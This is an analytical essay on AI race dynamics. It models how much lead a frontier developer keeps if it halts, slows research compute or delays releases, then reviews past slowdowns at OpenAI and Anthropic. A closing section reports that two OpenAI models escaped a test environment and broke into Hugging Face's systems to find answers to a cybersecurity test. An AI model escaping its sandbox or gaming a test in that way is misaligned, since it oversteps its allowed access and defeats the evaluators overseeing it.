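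His model also has no diffusion once the follower is ahead. In practice, a halted leader could learn from the follower, especially if the follower published its weights, and would restart from a better position. Leaving this out makes a long halt look slightly worse for the leader than it would be.

A leader that plans to stop could also try to slow the follower. In Gan's calibration, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The gains are modest because slowing one source of the follower's progress leaves the other intact. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of these measures. The defences against distillation and the chip restrictions of 2026 would have to be very effective to add even three months.

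### Where the twelve months come from

Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 that the group says it put together in "the better part of a week". The group estimates that the US leads by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The group doesn't show how it arrived at the one-year estimate.

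The 81% depends on the same judgement. Gan worked out what diffusion share would make a 12-month catch-up consistent with a six-month lag, rather than measuring how much Chinese developers gain from diffusion, so the share can't be used to confirm the 12 months. It is also very sensitive to the lag. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, his simple formula gives a share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag, and the measured lags cover that whole range.

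The same group, the AI Futures Project, earlier explained the small gap differently in *Why America Wins*. It expected China to be three to six months behind despite having a fifth of America's computing power, because each country divides its chips among many companies and uses, and China could keep up by concentrating its chips in one project. That advantage wouldn't fade as the gap closed, so to the extent that it explains why followers are close, they would catch a leader that stopped in less than 12 months.

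Gan's figures allow a rough check against the number of chips. In his 12-month case, the follower's own research runs at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would give. The Institute for Progress's estimate for the Chinese laboratories was a sixteenth, or about 6%. Under Gan's rule that four times the chips gives twice the speed, a sixteenth of the chips gives a quarter of the speed. That speed is just below the 0.27 in the second row of his table and corresponds to a catch-up time of a little over nine months.

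This check assumes that the follower's researchers get as much out of each chip as the leader's, and that one follower could use all of China's chips. If either assumption is too generous, catching up would take longer. Still, the check relies on a separate estimate, and it suggests that 12 months is on the high side.

A projection by scaling01 has Chinese models matching Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its release, with an uncertainty band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. This is similar to Gan's figures mostly by coincidence, so it does little to confirm them. The projection doesn't include fading diffusion. It is longer than the six-month lag because Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of the American trend line.

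The projection shows that catch-up time depends on how far ahead the leader is on the day it stops, which is not apparent from Gan's formula. A leader that halts just after an unusually large advance would take longer to catch than the recent lag suggests, even if the follower borrows nothing. One that halts just before its next release would be caught sooner, unless it has already built the next model and keeps it private.

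Nobody has measured the diffusion share directly. *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, argues that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing the American companies might be enough to slow the whole world without a treaty. Its author admits this is speculation and lists the share of each foreign release that derives from American models among the statistics someone should collect. Until someone does, a range of 50% to 80% is reasonable, but only as an assumption.

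### Does the leader's old work keep helping?

Gan's model also assumes that diffusion weakens in proportion to the gap, so a follower that has closed half the gap gets half as much help. There is no direct evidence for this assumption, and it affects the result more than the diffusion share does.

If the help instead continued at full strength, the follower would not slow down and would catch up in six months, whatever its diffusion share. At the other extreme, the help might stop on the day of the halt, leaving the follower with only its own research. The table compares the three assumptions for a six-month lag, again by simple calculation.

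| Help from the leader after it halts | Catch-up time, 50% share | Catch-up time, 80% share | Lead left after 3 months, 80% share | Lead left after 6 months, 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues in full until the follower draws level | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Fades as the gap closes (Gan) | 8.3 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Stops at once | 12.0 | 30.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The bottom row is hard to achieve. The leader can't take back what it has published or make rivals forget that a result is possible. It would also have to withdraw its best models from sale. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would instead keep models available, because it requires companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Followers could go on distilling those models.

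In the first months of a halt, the top row is probably closest to the truth. A follower six months behind still has a lot to learn from the leader: methods in papers it has not tried, practice environments it has not bought, and answers from the leader's models, which it can still query. The models the follower is about to release already reflect what it learned before the halt. A three-month halt would end before the follower had used up much of this, and the leader would lose close to three months of its lead.

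Gan's assumption becomes more believable over a longer halt. Followers copy the easiest things first, which leaves whatever the leader has hidden or achieved through sheer computing power. Distilled models have matched their teachers on mathematics tests, but nobody has shown that a follower can match a frontier model across its full range of abilities. A follower might therefore close most of the gap in six months and take much longer to close the rest.

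Theft would shorten the time more than any of this. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined government. A follower that stole the leader's weights would catch up at once, and a halt would give spies more time to steal the leader's best model before a better one replaced it. But the group argues that in the long run a pause might increase the United States' lead at the most dangerous levels of capability, if companies used it to improve their security quickly. China could then no longer steal those models soon after American companies built them.

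## What if the leader only slows down, or delays its releases?

Few people who want to pace AI are asking for a long halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to improve their models more slowly and predicted that progress would still seem fast. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, points out that his proposal lets companies keep training. The proposal would also put independent evaluators inside the companies and have companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, with global coordination to follow. According to ChinaTalk, US regulation seems to be heading instead towards making companies test new models for longer before they release them.

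A leader that slows down still gives followers new things to copy, but it also keeps advancing. Whether and how quickly followers catch up depends mostly on how the leader's reduced speed compares with the speed of their own research.

### The slowest speed that keeps the lead

In Gan's model the follower moves at a + δG, where a is its own research and δG is the help it gets from diffusion across a gap G. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν, the gap changes every month by

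change in gap = ν − a − δG

These forces balance when the gap reaches

G* = (ν − a) / δ

The gap approaches this resting point along the curve

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*) e^(−δt)

where G₀ is the gap at the start of the slowdown.

If the leader moves faster than the follower could through its own research alone, the resting gap is above zero and the follower never catches up. The follower gains while the gap is wide and there is plenty to copy, but copying helps less as the gap narrows, until the follower's total speed falls to the leader's. If the leader's speed equals that of the follower's own research (ν = a), the gap keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, because the follower would gain even with nothing to copy.

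With an 80% diffusion share, a is a fifth of the leader's old speed, so the leader could slow down by almost 80% and stay ahead. With a 50% share, it could slow down by almost half.

The Soviet effort to copy American microchips is a loose historical parallel. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* retells a story from Chris Miller's *Chip War* in which a Soviet official told engineers to copy a smuggled chip exactly. Miller argues that this policy kept the Soviet Union permanently in second place. But the American chip industry was advancing at full speed, so the story doesn't show what happens when the leader slows down. The parallel is also loose because Chinese laboratories do original research, which the Soviet engineers had orders not to do.

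### A year at half speed

The table shows how much lead remains if a leader that is six months ahead halves its speed. The lead is measured in months of progress at the leader's old speed.

| Diffusion share | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0% | 3.0 | 0 | Follower ahead | None |

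With an 80% share, about 38% of the lead remains however long the slowdown lasts. With a 50% share, the lead shrinks towards zero, and without diffusion it disappears in 12 months.

If the leader works at half speed for a year, it makes six months less progress. For diffusion shares between 50% and 80%, its lead shrinks by only 3.0 to 3.8 months, because the follower slows down too. The follower makes between 9 and 10 months of progress that year instead of 12.

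These figures assume that the help starts to fade as soon as the gap narrows, which is doubtful for the first few months. If the help never faded, the whole lead would be gone after a year. A compromise is to assume the follower keeps its full speed for six months and then drops to the speed Gan's formula gives. The leader then loses 3.4 to 4.2 months of its lead over the year, only slightly more than before, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the assumption about the early months.

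As in a full halt, a public tracker might not show the loss. With an 80% share, half the lead would be gone after a year, but the measured lag would still be 6.0 months because the leader would be taking twice as long to cover the same distance. If the leader had to stop completely once the gap had settled at 2.25 months, the follower would catch up in 6.9 months, compared with 12.1 months if the leader had stopped at the outset.

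### When the leader speeds up again

After a slowdown, as after a halt, the lead grows back towards six months if the diffusion share is above zero. The shortfall halves every 5.2 months with an 80% share and every 8.3 months with a 50% share. Without diffusion, the lost lead never comes back unless the leader later goes faster than it did before the slowdown.

The timing of a slowdown therefore matters. A six-month halt followed by six months at full speed gives up as much progress as a year at half speed. But by the same formulas, the halt leaves the leader 3.1 to 4.1 months ahead at the end of the year, about a month more than the half-speed year does. An early halt narrows the gap sooner, so the follower has less to borrow for the rest of the year. However, the leader is only 1.3 to 1.9 months ahead when it restarts, and an error in measuring the lag could mean that the follower is already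 in front.

The lead might also not recover fully. During a slowdown, a follower has more reason to build up its own research, as ByteDance is trying to do by giving up distilling other companies' models. If *a* rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and stayed there, the lead would recover to only 4.5 months.

### Cutting the computing power for research

Regulators can't set a company's speed directly, so most proposals limit something they can count. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, with the results and most of the code made public. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Gan assumes that a company at full speed uses 50% for this, so the proposal would cut that share to a tenth of its size.

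Under Gan's rule, four times the chips gives twice the speed, so half the computing power gives 71% of the speed and a quarter of the power gives half the speed. The table applies this rule to a six-month lead. The first figure in each pair is for an 80% diffusion share and the second is for a 50% share.

| Research computing power left | Speed | Lead after 12 months | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
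| A half | 71% | 4.2 / 3.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 |
| A quarter | 50% | 3.0 / 2.2 | 2.25 / 0 |
| A tenth | 32% | 1.9 / 0.8 | 0.9 / follower ahead after 16 months |

Halving the computing power for research therefore shortens the lead by about two months in the first year and by at most three and a half months in the long run.

The Institute for Progress equates each doubling of computing power with 3.25 months of progress, which gives a similar answer. A leader with half the chips would reach each level of capability 3.25 months later, but the follower would have less to copy in the meantime, so the lead would shrink by less than 3.25 months. ChinaTalk uses the same reasoning to argue that American laboratories could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground than people expect. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power, so the last chips a company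 adds contribute little.

This conversion treats the delay as a one-off, after which the leader continues at its old pace. That probably understates the effect of a long slowdown, because a company that runs fewer experiments for two years will find fewer improvements. Gan's rule accounts for this by lowering the leader's speed for as long as the cut lasts.

Deep cuts are more dangerous under both rules. A cut to a tenth is 3.3 doublings, or almost 11 months, which is more than the measured lead. The AI Futures Project expects the real slowdown to be milder because published safety research would also teach companies something about capabilities, which it assumes is worth another 5% of computing power. The leader would then run at 45% of its old speed, and with a 50% diffusion share the follower would need 28 months to pass it instead of 16. Companies could also reduce the effect of the cut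 by generating training data in advance, and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. All of this protects the lead, but safety researchers also gain less time than the percentages suggest.

In Gan's full model, where AI speeds up research, the leader can go as low as 0.86% of its computing power without ever losing first place. At 0.5%, with 25% on safety, the follower passes it after about 20 months. Gan gets the 0.86% by squaring the speed of the follower's own research, put at 13% of the leader's, and multiplying by the usual 50%, so the result depends heavily on how much the follower relies on diffusion. For the followers in Gan's comparison with diffusion shares of 61% and 41%, the same calculation gives minimums of about 4% and 9%. At the AI Futures Project's 5%, the leader would stay ahead of the first but not the second.

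A leader can stay in first place and still have little time to react. In Gan's analysis, a leader with 5% on research and 25% on safety stays ahead throughout, but when its lead is smallest, the follower would need only 4.5 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought is more optimistic. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the United States may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power. A company that trains more slowly still has its chips and can return them to research. He considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while American companies could not. If each doubling of the ratio is worth 3.25 months, a ratio of 9 to 1 is worth about 10 months. If three American companies each held a third of their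 country's chips and China pooled all of its own, the ratio would be 3 to 1, worth about 5 months.

Most of the safety rules legislators have discussed are far milder than any of these cuts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists demands such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure. It argues that such tests cost very little compared with a training run. Even if they took 2% of a company's computing power, the delay would be about three days at 3.25 months per doubling.

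### Holding models back

A release delay works differently, because the leader keeps building at full speed. If the leader starts holding each new model for h months longer, and followers can learn only from public models, then followers respond to the *published lead*, their distance to the leader's best released model. The *true lead*, their distance to the leader's best unreleased model, is h months longer.

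The follower keeps pace when its own research and the help from released models add up to the leader's speed. That happens when

published lead = (1 − a) / δ

which is the same six months as before the delay. In the long run, then, the published lead returns to six months and the true lead grows to 6 + h.

The switch to delayed releases looks much worse from outside. If the delay is h months, the leader releases nothing new for the first h months, so the follower closes in just as it would during a halt. The table shows a three-month delay that begins when the leader is six months ahead. For simplicity, the leader is assumed to have had no unreleased models before the delay.

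| Diffusion share | Published lead when releases resume | True lead when releases resume | Published lead a year later | True lead a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Any public index would show the leader losing almost half its advantage within three months, even though its true lead would have grown slightly. Without diffusion, the delay does not affect the follower. The true lead stays at six months and the published lead at three for as long as the policy lasts.

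ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion with a rougher calculation. If learning from American models gives Chinese laboratories about six months of progress, and American companies hold their models for six months longer, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap and possibly widen it. *America First* also distinguishes public from internal progress, and speculates that American laboratories could together slow the progress the public sees without giving up their lead.

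If the leader released nothing new for longer than the follower's catch-up time, which is 8 to 12 months for these diffusion shares, the follower would have the best model on the market. American companies would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese labs.

### When a delay doesn't protect the lead

The argument depends on followers learning only from released models, but they also learn through gossip, hiring and early demonstrations, such as OpenAI's preview of o3.

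Suppose a fraction s of the help comes through released models and the rest leaks straight from the leader's unreleased work. The true lead then settles at

true lead = 6 + s × h

If half the help leaks, a three-month delay adds only 1.5 months to the lead. If all of it leaks, the delay adds nothing, but the true lead still doesn't fall below six months. Theft is worse, because the longer the delay, the further ahead a stolen model is of anything on sale.

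Good defences against distillation would also make delays less useful, since followers would already be learning less from each release. These defences protect programming least because, as ChinaTalk points out, a company can't hide the actions its model takes on a customer's computer, so a delay would probably matter most for programming.

Nobody has run a clean test of what happens when followers lose access to fresh models, but the distillation defences come close to one. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Sources told Reuters that the model was late partly because of those defences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In the same period, Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model.

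Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects the defences to affect such intermediate releases first. Developers make these by training an existing model further, and another model's answers help most at that stage. New flagships need large pretraining runs and depend more on chips. If he is right, a release delay would slow a follower's updates within months but affect its next base model much less. Z.ai's delay supports this only weakly, because the account relies on unnamed sources and the new chip limits came at about the same time.

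A release delay gives testers more time with each model before the public can use it, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing. During a delay, the company's own staff could be working with models far ahead of anything outsiders have seen. The AI Futures Project would prefer that models reach the public before companies use them for their own AI research, so that society has time to respond. Release delays preserve the lead best because they don't slow the leader's internal development, but people who worry about losing control of AI inside a laboratory see that development as the main danger.

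### Does the lead limit the slowdown?

Amodei has argued for years that the United States needs a lead before it can slow down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. By September 2026 he was asking for a slowdown, but one no larger than the American lead. President Trump opposes any slowdown. According to Kumari, he says that "whoever wins AI wins".

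Amodei's limit is exact if the follower borrows nothing from the leader, or if the help it gets from borrowing never fades. If the help does fade, the limit is looser than he suggests. A leader that starts six months ahead and runs at half speed for two years would give up 12 months of progress, twice its lead, and still be 0.8 to 2.4 months ahead. That margin is small, given how roughly anyone can measure the lag. But it means a democracy could slow by more than its lead without falling behind, as long as it still moved faster than its rival could through its own research alone.

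ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. It expects limits on computing power to erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, and says this strengthens the case for the United States to regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. China's shortage of chips matters to the argument because a follower with spare chips could speed up its research once it saw the leader slow down.

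For moderate cuts, the arithmetic supports ChinaTalk's conclusion. A leader that kept half its research computing power would keep most of its lead for at least a year, and one that kept a quarter would keep a third to a half of its lead. The conclusion is much less secure for a cut to a tenth, because a follower that did half of its research itself would be ahead within a year and a half. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, but the outcome depends on how fast Chinese laboratories could progress on their own, which can't be worked out from that estimate alone.

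### A lead that never feels large enough

Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, doubts that better measurements would settle the argument. The people in Washington who could not say how large a lead would be enough still wanted the United States to get further ahead before it slowed down. Amodei advises keeping the lead as large as possible, which also doesn't specify how large is enough. One way to enlarge the lead is to develop American AI faster, which is the opposite of pacing.

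Qian thinks the obstacle is mainly psychological. Chinese models have trailed on every general measure for years, yet people keep finding other reasons to believe that China is about to win. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of it, and that power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Another is researchers returning from America, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

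How far ahead the leader needs to start depends on the planned slowdown and the lead it wants to keep at the end. Suppose the United States plans a year at half speed and wants to finish at least three months ahead. By the same formulas, it would need to start about six months ahead if the diffusion share is 80%, seven if it is 50%, and nine if there is no diffusion. Researchers measured a lead of six to seven months in autumn 2026, and unreleased models may add one or two more. That would be enough for the first two cases and nearly enough for the third.

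However, the three months are a political choice, and Qian's objection applies fully to them. Someone who fears that China has a hidden advantage can always ask for six or twelve months instead. A release delay would add to the difficulty, because the published lead would shrink quickly at first, while the companies would hold the evidence that the true lead was growing.

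## Does the answer change when AI systems do the research?

The calculations in the last two sections assume that the leader advances at a steady speed, apart from the slowdown. That fits the recent past, as Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The assumption would fail if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI, because each better model would help build the next one sooner. A one-month lead would then represent a growing gap in capability.

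### A steady lag and a growing gap

Gan's 18-month scenario, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, shows how large this effect could be. The leader's monthly speed, as a share of that scale, is

speed = 1.23% × 2^(t/12) × 10^F

Here t is the number of months since the start and F is the leader's level, from 0 to 1. The middle factor comes from the leader's growing stock of chips, and the last comes from its models, which help with the research. Gan assumes the same chips produce research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. With both factors, the leader progresses 28 times as fast at the end of the run as at the start, and covers the second half of the scale in about three months.

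The table uses Gan's equations to show what a lag of exactly six months means at different dates.

| Month | Leader's level | Gap to a follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 29% | 20% |
| 15 | 49% | 32% |
| 18 | 100% | 71% |

In month 6, the follower has just automated machine-learning engineering, and the leader's AI is only slightly better. In month 18, the leader's AI outperforms every human scientist, while the follower's is less than a third of the way up the scale.

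The follower in Gan's model borrows from the leader, so if both sides race at full speed, his equations give a lag that falls from six months to about five by the end of the run. The gap still grows from 6% of the scale to 64%. Someone who watched only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

### Early and late halts

If the leader stops for three months at the very start of the run, it finishes in month 19.1 instead of month 18, a delay of 1.1 months. The delay is shorter than the pause because the leader keeps accumulating chips and misses only the slowest part of the run. If it stops in month 15 instead, it finishes in month 20.6, a delay of 2.6 months.

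The difference in lead is larger. After the early halt, the leader is 4% of the scale ahead of the follower, when it would otherwise have been 7.5% ahead. After the late halt, it is 20% ahead instead of 64%.

However, the leader stays ahead in both cases. Gan finds that in a full-speed race the catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9. A leader that halts late therefore gives up far more capability but has nearly as long before the follower passes it. This depends on his assumption that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, however wide the gap is. At the end of the run, copying alone would move the follower almost 7% of the scale a month, more than five times the leader's speed at the start. A follower short of chips might not manage that, in which case the leader could safely halt for longer.

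Rules that slow the leader mainly towards the end leave it with a smaller lead. Gan tests a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the estimated danger under a limit, and a rule that makes researchers work with a model from some months earlier. The leader's lead shrinks to 1.5 months at its smallest under the ceiling and 3.9 months under the older-model rule, compared with 4.5 months under the last section's 5% limit on research computing power, which spreads the delay over the whole run.

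These rules can also make a catastrophe more likely in his model. The chance is 80% if both sides race, but 97% with the risk ceiling and 87% with the older-model rule, because the unrestrained follower catches up with the leader when both have highly dangerous models. The chance falls to 41% with the 5% limit and a quarter of computing power going to safety research. Gan chose the underlying risk figures for illustration, so the order of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages.

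### Whose research speeds up?

A company's staff usually get its best model first. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and during those weeks it could speed up only Anthropic's research. After a release, rivals with access can use the same model, and a good open-weight model helps anyone with the chips to run it.

The next table applies the earlier simple catch-up formula to a leader that has doubled its speed and a follower that starts six months behind. The figures are for after the lead has had a year or two to settle. Where there are two figures, the first assumes an 80% diffusion share and the second 50%.

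| What doubles in speed | Lag (months) | Gap (months of progress at the old speed) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 12.1 / 8.3 |
| The leader's research only | 6.8 / 9.0 | 13.5 / 18 | 17.3 / 16.6 |
| Both sides' own research | 6 | 12 | 12.1 / 8.3 |
| Both sides' own research, and copying | 3 | 6 | 6.0 / 4.2 |

With an 80% share, if only the leader doubles its speed, its capability gap more than doubles, but the follower's lag grows by less than a month. If everyone's speed doubles, including the speed of copying, the follower catches up in half the time, and a halt of any given length becomes twice as risky.

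The leaders' chips favor the second row, because automated researchers need chips to run. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A company with a sixteenth of the computing power could run fewer than 2,000 on the same terms. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to compound.

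Extra researchers help less if the remaining discoveries are harder to make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and notes that several prominent researchers think agents are making only the easiest discoveries. If so, the leader's 30,000 agents will soon make all the easy discoveries, and a follower with 2,000 agents can make the same ones a little later.

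Other limits would also hit the leader first. At Anthropic, people reviewing code have become the bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that some improvements have a ceiling. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to speed up some parts of model-building much more than others, so progress could surge and then stall. A follower would narrow the gap again during the stall.

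They also think progress is more likely to speed up first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A leader could then pull far ahead in those fields while staying only a few months ahead in the rest.

### How strong is the feedback now?

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much AI they use in research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Anthropic rated the work from internal messages and documents, and found none at AL5.

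Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI said in September it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep climb from late July began when staff got the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it for more than a month before customers did.

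Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

On 5 November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent assessment of Anthropic's pace in October. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that progress there had about doubled. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR had more access than other outsiders but acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached conclusions on it.

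IFP notes that Epoch AI's public benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line. Both results could be right if the acceleration is recent, or if it has so far happened mostly inside one company. In that case, the lead over followers would be growing in a way that public indexes can't yet detect.

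Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, asked whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They mean progress that keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. Their condition is

(return to research) × r × 6.5 > 1

The term r is the proportional increase in a laboratory's research when its model improves by one point on the ECI. The return to research is how fast training methods become more efficient, divided by how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when the methods become about 2.7 times as efficient. Roughly, one extra point yields r more research, and the next model gains 6.5 × r points. The acceleration feeds itself if that gain exceeds the original point, which requires r to be above about 15%.

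They estimate that r is at most about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff came to report that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that such staff surveys are hard to calibrate. If the true gain was twofold, r would be only about 4%. But the paper also lists a 2026 estimate that methods become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. In a 2026 note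 for METR, two of the paper's writers call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up, so a steady trend line doesn't rule out self-amplification. Development can also move fast without being self-amplifying.

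### Slowing down early or late

Gan's tenfold speed-up is therefore an assumption about a stage that AI has not reached. If research continues to accelerate only mildly, a month's lead will represent about as much capability next year as it does now, and the earlier estimates of what a leader loses by slowing down will hold. If something like his scenario begins, the leader will lose much less capability by slowing down early than by slowing down late.

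Demand for a slowdown will probably be strongest late. Gan puts three quarters of the leader's risk in the second half of the scale, which is the last three months at full speed. The fear of losing will be strongest then too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the US can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios.

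IFP proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research that seem most dangerous, and moving chips and staff to safer work once a company crosses one. This has little downside if the acceleration never comes. If it does come, a company might cross the threshold when each month of delay already sets it back a lot. To avoid this, a government would have to set the threshold low or act before it had proof.

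The best time for the leader to pause can depend on how long the scenario lasts. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a single pause reduces the risk most if it starts in month 0. When he extends the scenario to 36 months, the best start is month 14.8. In both versions, the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower passes it.

For a near-term slowdown, the best evidence of a change is METR's estimate for Anthropic. If the leaders alone have doubled their speed, each month they halt gives up twice as much capability as before, but over time they would build a lead that takes followers longer to close. None of these measurements covers a Chinese developer, so they can't show whether Moonshot's or DeepSeek's research has sped up as well. With an 80% diffusion share, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 17 months if only the leaders have doubled their speed, 12 if the followers'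 own research is also twice as fast, and six if the followers also copy twice as fast.

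## What have real slowdowns cost?

Developers have held back finished models or paused training several times since 2019. No Chinese developer overtook an American company that did so, and any company that lost its place lost it to another American one. But every slowdown was short or partial, so together they are weak evidence of how much a longer one would set a developer back.

### Early cases, 2019 to 2023

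In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

Other groups had reproduced GPT-2 by then. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model of the same size, in May. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2, trained with code adapted from Grover and about $50,000 of cloud computing. The same month, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI did not have the largest such model again until GPT-3, in May 2020. Withholding GPT-2 probably didn't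 cause OpenAI to fall behind in size, because it had described its method and never stopped its own research.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, it explained that it did not want to speed up progress by demonstrating new capabilities. It released Claude that month because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and won the first mass market for chatbots, so Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting. Any lasting effect on its models' capabilities is harder to see, since Claude 3 Opus took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) a year later.

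OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, the company said it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. One reason was that it feared setting off a race. OpenAI had asked forecasters how much the launch might speed up rivals. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI did not wait. No rival released a better model during the delay or for almost a year after the launch.

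In all three cases the company held back a model but kept working on new ones. The results fit the argument that a leader loses little of its true lead by delaying a release, but GPT-4 was so far ahead in 2022 that OpenAI would have stayed in front under almost any policy.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. This time, OpenAI slowed training itself.

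OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then let work resume one project at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

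OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the hold lasted at most five and a half weeks. The real delay could be shorter, depending on when the company had planned to start the run.

OpenAI also slowed its next model, Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking skills. This might be the first time a leading laboratory has committed to slowing a model over cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the delay, so outsiders can't tell how late it was.

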